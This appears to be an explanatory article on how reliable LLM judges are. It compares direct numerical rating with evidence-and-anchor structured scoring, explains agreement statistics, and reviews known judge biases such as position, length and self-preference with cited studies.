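# Reliability of LLM judges that extract evidence, match it to anchors and compute the score

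## What an LLM judge does and how its reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates a text, usually the output of another language model. Researchers use LLM judges to compare systems and label data, and some developers release a reply only if it passes the judge. They use LLM judges mainly because human annotators are slow and expensive. Open-ended text also has no answer key, so a program cannot check it the way it can check a sum or test code. The judge receives the text, a rubric, and normally the task that prompted the text. The rubric is the full set of scoring rules, and each requirement in it is a criterion.

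### Two procedures for producing a score

In direct rating, the judge itself chooses a score. Most judges that state a verdict in words or figures use a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, according to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of judging in software engineering. In structured scoring, the judge quotes evidence and picks a category, and ordinary code computes the score.

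Suppose a customer tells a shop that a parcel is five days late and asks what to do. The shop's chatbot replies: "Sorry about the delay. Your parcel should arrive soon. If it hasn't come by Friday, you can ask for a refund." One criterion in the rubric is that the reply gives the customer a usable next step. Under direct rating, the judge reads the reply and the criterion and returns a score, such as 6 out of 10. The rubric may describe what a 6 looks like, but the judge still chooses the number.

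Structured scoring breaks the same job into steps. The first is evidence extraction, in which the judge quotes or points to the passages that bear on the criterion, here "you can ask for a refund". The judge then compares the quotation with behavioural anchors, which are written descriptions of observable behaviour that each define one level of the scale. The anchors might be "names no action", "names an action but not how to take it" and "names an action and how to take it". The judge chooses the middle one without giving a number, a step called anchored classification. Code then converts the three anchors to 0, 5 and 10, so the reply gets a 5. A formula set in advance is a fixed mapping, and it always gives the same score for the same categories. Evaluators can instead use a fitted mapping, where they estimate the formula's parameters from examples that people have scored.

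A judge can give an overall judgment, which is one verdict on the whole text, or a split judgment, in which separate verdicts on parts of the text or on individual criteria are combined afterwards. Structured scoring usually splits the judgment, but a judge can also split it without structured scoring, by rating each criterion directly.

Researchers disagree about how to produce the score. Some think the judge should choose the number, because a capable model can weigh considerations that no list of anchors covers. Others think the judge should only find evidence and pick categories, and a fixed formula that anyone can inspect should compute the score. Supporters of fitted mappings keep the separate verdicts but want to use human scores to determine how much each one counts. Still others think that no procedure is always best, and that evaluators have to choose one for each task by testing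 it against human annotators.

### Consistency, agreement and validity

Calling a judge "reliable" can mean several things. Run-to-run consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same input again. Inter-judge agreement is how often different judge models give the same verdict, and human agreement is how closely a judge matches human annotators. Validity is whether the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. If the parcel reply got a 6 mostly for its polite apology, the 6 is not a valid score for usable next steps, even if many other judges and people would give the same score.

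A judge that returned 6 for every reply would be perfectly consistent from run to run and have no value. Real judges can also be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 replies three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the replies, yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human annotators. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 92.3% and 0.340. The annotators' own scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so noise in the human ratings cannot explain the judges' low correlations. These judges are old and small, so their correlations are weak evidence about current ones, but the point about consistency applies to judges of any size.

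Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because different models can share the same errors. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three senior law students grade GPT-5.4's reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the LLM judges' agreement with each other was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Their correlations with the students' average ratings were lower: 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are reliable but no substitute for people.

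That conclusion needs some care, because the students' alpha among themselves was only 0.09. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's ratings, the standard formula for averaged ratings gives a reliability of about 0.23 for the average of three students. Even an error-free judge would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48. This rough calculation suggests that noise in the human ratings accounts for a good part of the weak correlation.

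Evaluators also gain less from asking one judge several times when its runs share errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes over repeated runs on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the judge must pick the better of two responses. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors in different runs was 0.94 to 0.97. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, all below the 50% expected from random guessing.

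A judge's agreement with people is better evidence of validity than its agreement with other models, but neither establishes it. If the annotators and the judge both favour long replies, they will agree on scores that partly measure length. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that biased or oversimplified guidelines can also produce high agreement among human annotators.

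### The agreement statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read, but two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level and negative when it is below chance.

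Suppose a judge and a human each mark 100 replies as pass or fail. Both pass 80, both fail 5, only the judge passes 10 and only the human passes 5. They agree on 85% of the replies. The judge passes 90% and the human 85%. If they had labelled independently at those rates, both would pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the replies and both would fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. The low figure reflects a real weakness, since the judge failed only 5 of the 15 replies that the human failed.

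A common convention calls kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. These bands can mislead when one label dominates. Raina and colleagues' law students agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but their kappa was 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so the agreement expected by chance was close to 100%. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected statistics, and readers generally need both.

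On a scale with several levels, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the judge puts at level *i* and the human at level *j*, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and *k* is the number of levels. On a five-level scale, a miss by one level counts one sixteenth as much as a miss by four. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM judge using a five-level score matched the experts' combined label exactly on only 66.7% of items, but QWK was 0.84. The high QWK is reassuring if near misses do little harm, but less so if a pass mark lies between two neighbouring levels.

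The other common statistics differ mainly in what they count as a match.

| Statistic | When it is high |
|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | The raters disagree much less than chance would predict; it allows any number of raters, missing ratings and several kinds of scale |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Most of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items, and little from the raters or from noise |
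| Spearman's rank correlation | Two raters put the items in nearly the same order |
| Kendall's rank correlation | Two raters agree, for most pairs of items, on which of the pair is better |
| Macro F1 | The judge finds most items in every category with few false alarms, and rare categories count as much as common ones |

In the example of 100 replies, taking the human's labels as correct, the judge's F1 is 0.91 for passes and 0.40 for fails. Macro F1 is their average, 0.66. It requires a single correct label for every item, and *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues that this makes it a poor measure on subjective tasks, where even experts disagree.

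The same statistic can measure different kinds of agreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025), for example, uses Krippendorff's alpha both for repeated runs of one judge and for judges against humans. ICC needs even more explanation because it has several forms. Some count a constant gap between raters' scores as disagreement, while others ignore it. Some describe the reliability of one rater, and others that of the average of several. *Metric Match* (2026) uses a form for averaged ratings, equal to item variance / (item variance + error variance / *k*), where *k* is the number of raters. If the item and error variances are equal, averaging three raters raises the value from 0.50 to 0.75 without any rater becoming more reliable.

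Correlation does not detect a constant offset, so a judge that is always too harsh can still correlate perfectly with people. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on rating how well a generated answer matched a reference answer. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 also had a kappa within or above the range of the human annotators. A constant offset doesn't affect how systems rank, but it matters when someone compares the score with a pass mark.

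A judge can be biased even when its agreement with humans is high on a statistic that is sensitive to harshness. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated researchers who compare groups of texts using a biased judge's scores. On rating scales, their significance tests produced false positives most often when the judge's QWK or ICC with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a small systematic bias is more likely to produce a significant difference when the judge's scores contain little random noise. Arawjo recommends having people score a random subset of the texts, estimating the judge's error from that subset and correcting the test accordingly, even when agreement is high.

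### Human-human agreement as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.6 between judge and human may be excellent or poor, depending on how closely human annotators agree with each other on the same items. Where no answer key exists, human judgment defines the right label, and people disagree. An individual annotator would not match the majority perfectly, so it makes little sense to expect a judge to.

Yang and colleagues' results show how much comparing a judge's kappa with human agreement can change its interpretation. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons between responses, their best judge reached a kappa of 0.753 with the annotators, while the kappa among the annotators themselves was 0.920. On 200 technical answers from the Judge's Verdict benchmark, the best judge reached only 0.620, but this was the better result because the human kappa was 0.562. Human agreement also has to be measured on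 the same items the judge is tested on. Across all 1,994 answers in that benchmark, Han and colleagues measured an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of annotators, far above the human kappa for the 200 technical answers.

A judge can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other by following their shared view without any one person's quirks. Han and colleagues call four such judges "super-consistent", including Mixtral 8x22B, which scored 0.813. They leave open whether these judges are more dependable than a person or just simplify difficult cases.

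### Replacing one annotator at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents the alt-test, which turns a comparison with human annotators into a yes-or-no decision about the judge. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator better matches the remaining annotators.

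Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl classify the parcel reply. Ben and Carl choose the middle anchor, as the judge did, and Ana chooses the lowest. With Ana left out, the judge matches both remaining people and Ana matches neither, so the item counts for the judge. With Ben left out, the judge and Ben each match Carl but not Ana, so they tie and the item counts for both.

Over all items, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share on which the judge does at least as well as annotator *j*, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which annotator *j* does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that annotator if a significance test supports

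$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the greater cost of human work. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. If the judge beats at least half of them, the test supports using it in place of a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine at least one model passed with some prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open models of the time.

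*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label everything, which crowdsourced data rarely meets. The procedure draws three human labels per item, swaps one at random for the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the swap over many resampled sets of items. By default, a judge passes if the data rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. The test was applied to 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset, covering 18 judges and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, 71 pairings passed, and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

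The task mattered at least as much as the model. Every judge passed on one dataset, CEBaB. None passed on Loneliness, although its human annotators agreed closely (alpha = 0.90), so a task with high human agreement can evidently still be hard for a judge.

Passing the test does seem to indicate accuracy where Omar and colleagues could check it. On an image dataset with known answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test becomes unreliable when human agreement is very low. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they advise using the test only at 0.2 or above. The test can also miss a bias that people and the judge share, as can any comparison with human labels.

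### How classical test theory can mislead

Evaluators without human labels may use statistics from classical test theory, which educational researchers developed to study exams. The theory treats an observed score as a true score plus error, and several of its coefficients need only one round of scoring. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such coefficients can reflect the texts and the checklist when they appear to measure the judge.

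The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which applies to checklists with yes-or-no verdicts, is the clearest case of a statistic that should not be read as the judge's reliability. It is high when a response that satisfies one element tends to satisfy the others. Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist elements was known in advance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong, but KR-20 was 0.5223 for those verdicts and 0.5231 for the verdicts a perfect judge would have given.

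This result follows from the design, which uses one judge and one prompt. Nothing about the judge varies, so the calculation cannot separate its errors from differences between the answers and between the checklist elements. In simulations, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how widely the answers differed in quality, while the error rate stayed the same. Two other coefficients, which readers can mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions, also failed when applied to error-free verdicts. The actual accuracy was 1, but the dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85.

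This evidence comes from one judge and artificial answers, but the argument about the design does not depend on either. Evaluators who have some correct labels can also compute the coefficient on those labels and report the judge's errors directly. Such a check showed that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones, a leniency that KR-20 did not reveal. For evaluators without labels, Zhu suggests rewording the judge's instructions several times and measuring how much the verdicts change. This measures the judge's sensitivity to wording but does not show whether its verdicts are right.

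## How LLM judges go wrong

Some failures of LLM judges arise because the judge has to choose a number, while others could occur with any output format. Judges that give no number, such as those that answer yes or no or pick the better of two responses, help distinguish the two kinds. They can't be sensitive to a numerical scale, and clustering near the top is mainly a problem of ratings. But judges that only pick a winner still change their verdicts on reruns and when someone rewords the prompt. They can also favour a position, a longer response or their own output. The halo effect, in which a general impression influences the verdicts on separate criteria, probably doesn't depend on numbers either. If this is right, structured scoring should help with scale sensitivity and clustering but leave most of the other failures in place.

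### Sensitivity to the numerical scale

A reply that earns 4 out of 5 ought to earn about 80 out of 100. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this by changing nothing but the range in the judge's prompt. GPT-5-mini answered questions from six benchmarks and then rated its answers on thirteen scales. Some were familiar, such as 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, and others were odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. The prompt asked for one number within the range and did not describe what any number meant. The researchers converted every score to a common scale of 0 to 100:

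$$S_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{raw}} - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

They then compared each score with the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale. Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 normalised points and 5.7% by more than 20. Shifts of more than 10 points were most common on the 0.74–1.48 scale, at 24.0%. Switching between ordinary scales, from 0–5 to 0–10, also moved 4.8% of scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 20.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. These counts include the judge's normal variation between runs, so the scale may not explain every shift.

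With two more benchmarks added, an average of 19.9% of scores changed on tasks that call for judgment, against 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. But the two groups overlap, and the gap depends partly on how IFEval is classified. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, counts as a judgment task, but only 9.9% of its scores changed, compared with 14.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition. IFEval had the most changes, at 26.0%. It counts as a judgment task, although a program can check most of its instructions. Counting it as checkable would make the averages 17.9% for judgment tasks and 14.6% for checkable ones.

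Odd range limits caused the largest shifts. In a separate test against the 0–100 scale, 59.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points on a range of 3.7 to 4.7, and 81.5% did on a range of 6.2 to 7.2. The judge seems to have kept using familiar numbers instead of the real maximum. On the 6.2–7.2 range, it gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the 3.7–4.7 range, its most common score was 4.6, which converts to exactly 10 points below the maximum, so the 59.2% figure may depend on how the calculation treats scores at the threshold. An odd limit does less harm when a familiar number lies close to it. On a range of 1.3 to 2.04, where 2.0 is nearly the maximum, only 12.1% of scores moved that much.

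The scale mainly affected the scores, not the order of the systems. Eight models kept the same ranking on all six scales in this comparison. Stronger judges' scores also tended to change less. Between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% of GPT-5.4's and 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

An evaluator can detect the problem by scoring the same items on two scales, converting the results to one scale and comparing them. Explaining what the top score means reduces the problem. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give a fully correct answer the maximum, the share of scores that moved on the 6.2–7.2 range fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. This suggests that the problem arises partly because the numbers have no stated meaning.

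### Clustering near the top of the scale

Judges often give nearly everything a high score. In Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten models' answers to MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot questions, an average score of 9.58 out of 10. High scores are a problem when the judge gives the same score to answers that differ in quality, but a high average alone isn't necessarily an error, because the answers may be good.

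Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested 12 open-weight judges on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges rated each response alone, with no reference answer. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 42.5%. On a 1-to-10 scale, 27.1% of pairs were ties. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 70B gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10. Girrbach and colleagues think judges are generous because most responses look good in isolation. Some of the ties may be fair, since GPT-4's preferences are not always right and some pairs may be equally good.

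Their remedy is to read the score from the model's internal values instead of from the number it writes. The evaluator can average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, or ask whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes". The evaluator can also train a probe, a small model that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations. All three methods give finer scores, and the same input always gets the same score. The two probability methods matched or beat written 1–10 ratings at picking the better response, raising average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The "yes" probability did worse at matching graded ratings, because most of its values were close to 0 or 1.

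Judges can also be too harsh. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1000. Eleven gave lower scores on average than the humans did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below the human scores and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 above, although each judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing numbers with behavioural anchors would not fully prevent this error, since a judge could still choose the top or bottom anchor too often.

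### Different verdicts on reruns

Girrbach and colleagues also had every judge rate each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 70B, 70–80% of ratings matched the judge's most frequent rating for that response. For Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained specifically for judging, only 40–50% did.

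Evaluators usually set the temperature to zero to keep a judge's verdicts the same between runs, but that doesn't fully work. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on Arena-Hard at temperature zero, with each judge picking the better of two fixed answers. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average, and its verdict changed at least once across the ten runs on 12.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs disagreed on 5.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's on only 0.13%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but a likely one is that cloud servers process many requests together, which slightly changes how they round numbers and can change a close verdict.

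These judges weren't choosing numbers, so the failure doesn't depend on a rating scale, but ratings may make it worse. On Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs disagreed on 3.6% of verdicts. When it rated MT-Bench answers separately from 1 to 10, two runs disagreed 14.7% of the time on which of two models had the better answer, or whether they tied. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks differ and the second figure combines the noise in two ratings.

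Most of the noise averages out over a large benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top five models were the same in all ten runs. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

### Sensitivity to prompt wording

Two instructions can ask the same question and still get different verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the instruction. One pair of instructions asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". To separate the effect of wording from ordinary rerun noise, the researchers also repeated each prompt unchanged and calculated

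$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

where $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items with the same verdict under both wordings and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share with the same verdict when the prompt is repeated. A negative value means that rewording changes more verdicts than a rerun does.

Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The average drop was 5.7 points on yes-or-no questions about facts, and 4.5 and 3.4 points on two tasks where the judge picked one of two texts. For Claude Opus 4.7, agreement fell by 18.0 points on coherence and 3.0 on facts. Rewording therefore reduced agreement even when judges didn't give a numerical score, but the drop was largest in the only task that used one. The scale may not be the whole reason. Coherence may simply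 be harder to judge, since it still had the largest drop after the researchers reduced its five levels to two.

Researchers don't know why particular wordings change the verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no wording that worked best everywhere, which is evidence against the explanation that some prompts are simply clearer than others. The default prompt ranked first for agreement with humans in only 5–24% of resamples of the data.

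### Position bias

When a judge compares two responses, the order in which it reads them can affect which one it picks. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces this finding to Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023 and also reported length bias and self-preference. To detect this position bias, evaluators swap the order of the responses and ask again. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses the term "position flip" for cases where the judge then prefers the other response.

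Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier flip rates of 25% to 50%. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing each pair of responses in both orders, and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. But Qwen3 8B's reliability across reruns was 0.992, so repeating the same prompt would not have revealed its position bias.

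A judge can also flip many verdicts and still show a small average gap, if it favours the first response in some pairs and the second in others. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the two responses were swapped, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

Position bias also varies with the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in one case. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.041 for the same model.

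Position bias does not seem to come only from missing the relevant evidence. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to choose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw, shown in both orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, it had identified the flaw in that order 92.0% of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 75.7%. Both judges were therefore able to find the flaw, but the test does not show whether they overlooked it in the other order or saw it and gave it too little weight.

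Switching to structured scoring would not necessarily remove position bias. A judge that scores one response at a time still reads a list of criteria or anchors, and their order could affect its scores much as the order of responses can affect a comparison.

### Length bias

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favor longer responses more than their content justifies. It is hard to measure because longer responses are often better. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores rose with length, but that correlation can't show whether the judges rewarded length or content.

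Recent findings about length bias conflict. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in response length and the verdict for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, and conclude that length bias is now small in this setting. But Bellibatlu and colleagues report that MT-Bench's human annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with the annotators on about 80% or more of the pairs that weren't ties, so they should usually have chosen the longer response too. The two studies selected pairs differently, but that probably doesn't explain a correlation so close to zero.

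A better test of length bias changes an answer's length but not its substance. *Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded answers in a way that a judge should not reward. On a scale where 0 means no preference and positive scores favour the expanded version, a Llama judge scored +0.44 and Claude scored −0.12. Both usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so Llama could recognise completeness but also favoured padding. Yang and colleagues added harmless filler text to responses and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

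Answer length can change which model a judge ranks higher. In Ayyagari's tests on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday instructions, three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. When Ayyagari kept only answers close in length to the benchmark's reference answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus 4.5.

### Preference for the judge's own outputs

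Self-preference means that a judge favours its own output more than the quality deserves. Ayyagari credits Panickssery and colleagues (2024) with showing that LLM judges recognise and prefer their own text. One explanation is that a judge favours text it finds predictable, and its own text usually is. This could also lead it to favour text from related models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) links the bias to response style and to the data used in the later stages of a judge's training.

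A strong model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them, so a gap between its ratings of its own answers and of other models' answers is weak evidence of bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The judges did not know who had written the answers. Revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%, and removing the rubric did not weaken it.

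*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reached a different result with ten judges. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 rated their own selections significantly higher than those of other models, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated theirs significantly lower. Once the analysis accounted for quality, no significant self-preference remained on any criterion, although judges varied considerably. The results may differ partly because this study had judges rate selections they had made, while the other had them rank answers they had written.

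A judge might also favour its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. This test can't fully separate a preference for familiar text from a false belief that affects both the judge's answer and its judgement. Either way, the score is too high, and it isn't clear that asking for a category instead of a number would correct this.

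### The halo effect between criteria

A halo effect might lead an LLM judge to give a reply a higher score for accuracy because its style is elegant. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces research on this effect in human raters back to Thorndike in 1920.

High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect, because good writers tend to do well on most criteria. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the harshness of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The differences between the actual and predicted scores suggest a halo effect if they are correlated across criteria. On the Brazilian essays, their average correlation ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

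Trained people may be no better than LLM judges. When LLM judges and human raters scored the same traits on two sets of English essays, the judges' median correlations were 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli added this comparison after an earlier one, which used different essays for judges and humans, suggested the opposite. Sunkavalli considers the question open.

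The effect probably arises partly because the judge scores every criterion in one reply, so its impression carries over from one score to the next. For six cheaper judges, asking about each criterion separately roughly halved the correlation between criterion scores. A judge that chooses anchors for several criteria in one reply could make the same mistake, even if it doesn't assign any numbers.

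## The case for asking the judge for a number

The main argument for direct rating is that a capable judge can recognise faults and merits that nobody wrote into the rubric. Suppose the shop's chatbot had told the customer to have their bank reverse the card payment, and had explained how. This reply names an action and how to take it, so it gets the top anchor and 10 points, although it is bad advice about a parcel that is five days late. The evaluator could add an anchor for bad advice, but the next reply may go wrong in some other way. A judge that chooses the number itself can deduct points for an unforeseen fault and decide how much it matters in that reply, while a simple weighted sum counts a fault the same every time.

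Separate verdicts can also miss what a text leaves out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a 2026 finding by Zhang that, where completeness mattered, judges with a detailed rubric did better when they gave an overall judgment. The survey also objects that a single number cannot show the reasons for the score.

Direct rating also takes little compute. The judge reads the text once and returns a few characters, whereas in structured scoring it must write out quotations and pick an anchor for each criterion. The number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of systems, so with 20 systems, one question takes 190 comparisons but only 20 ratings.

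### MT-Bench and G-Eval

Much of current practice goes back to two papers from 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 10, and a model's result is the average of its 160 scores. To check these scores, the researchers converted them into preferences between pairs of answers and compared those with the votes of 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed 81% of the time.

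Those figures leave out ties, which removes many of the hard cases. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 60% of the time, still close to the 63% rate at which people agreed with each other. The model is now more than three years old.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) offers more recent evidence for asking the judge for a number. Its judge's 1–5 scores correlated better with the average of 16 experts' scores than the experts' scores did with each other. This comparison gives the judge an advantage, because an average of 16 people's scores is much less noisy than one person's. Most scores were also near the maximum, which left little variation to compare.

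*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) dealt with a weakness in the scores that LLM judges give. Its judge received a criterion such as coherence, wrote its own list of evaluation steps and then gave a score. Liu and colleagues found that one number often dominated, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, and that judges gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Many texts of different quality therefore got the same score.

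### Weighting each score by its probability

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Normally the evaluator sees only the most likely score or a random draw. G-Eval uses all of them, multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Suppose a judge rates two replies from 1 to 5. For reply A, it gives a probability of 0.10 to a score of 3, 0.60 to a 4 and 0.30 to a 5. For reply B, it gives 0.10 to a 2, 0.35 to a 3 and 0.55 to a 4. The most likely score is 4 for both, so they tie. The weighted scores are

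$$A: 0.10 \times 3 + 0.60 \times 4 + 0.30 \times 5 = 4.20$$

$$B: 0.10 \times 2 + 0.35 \times 3 + 0.55 \times 4 = 3.45$$

The judge leaned towards a 5 for A and towards a 3 for B, and the weighted score keeps that difference.

Liu and colleagues tested this weighting on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. It raised GPT-3.5's rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated them by sampling 20 scores.

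Later evidence for weighting is stronger. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the weighted score with the most likely one across four judges and two benchmarks, and the weighted score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, GPT-4o rated each response separately from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation. Weighting raised its accuracy at identifying the better response from 84.0% to 88.0%.

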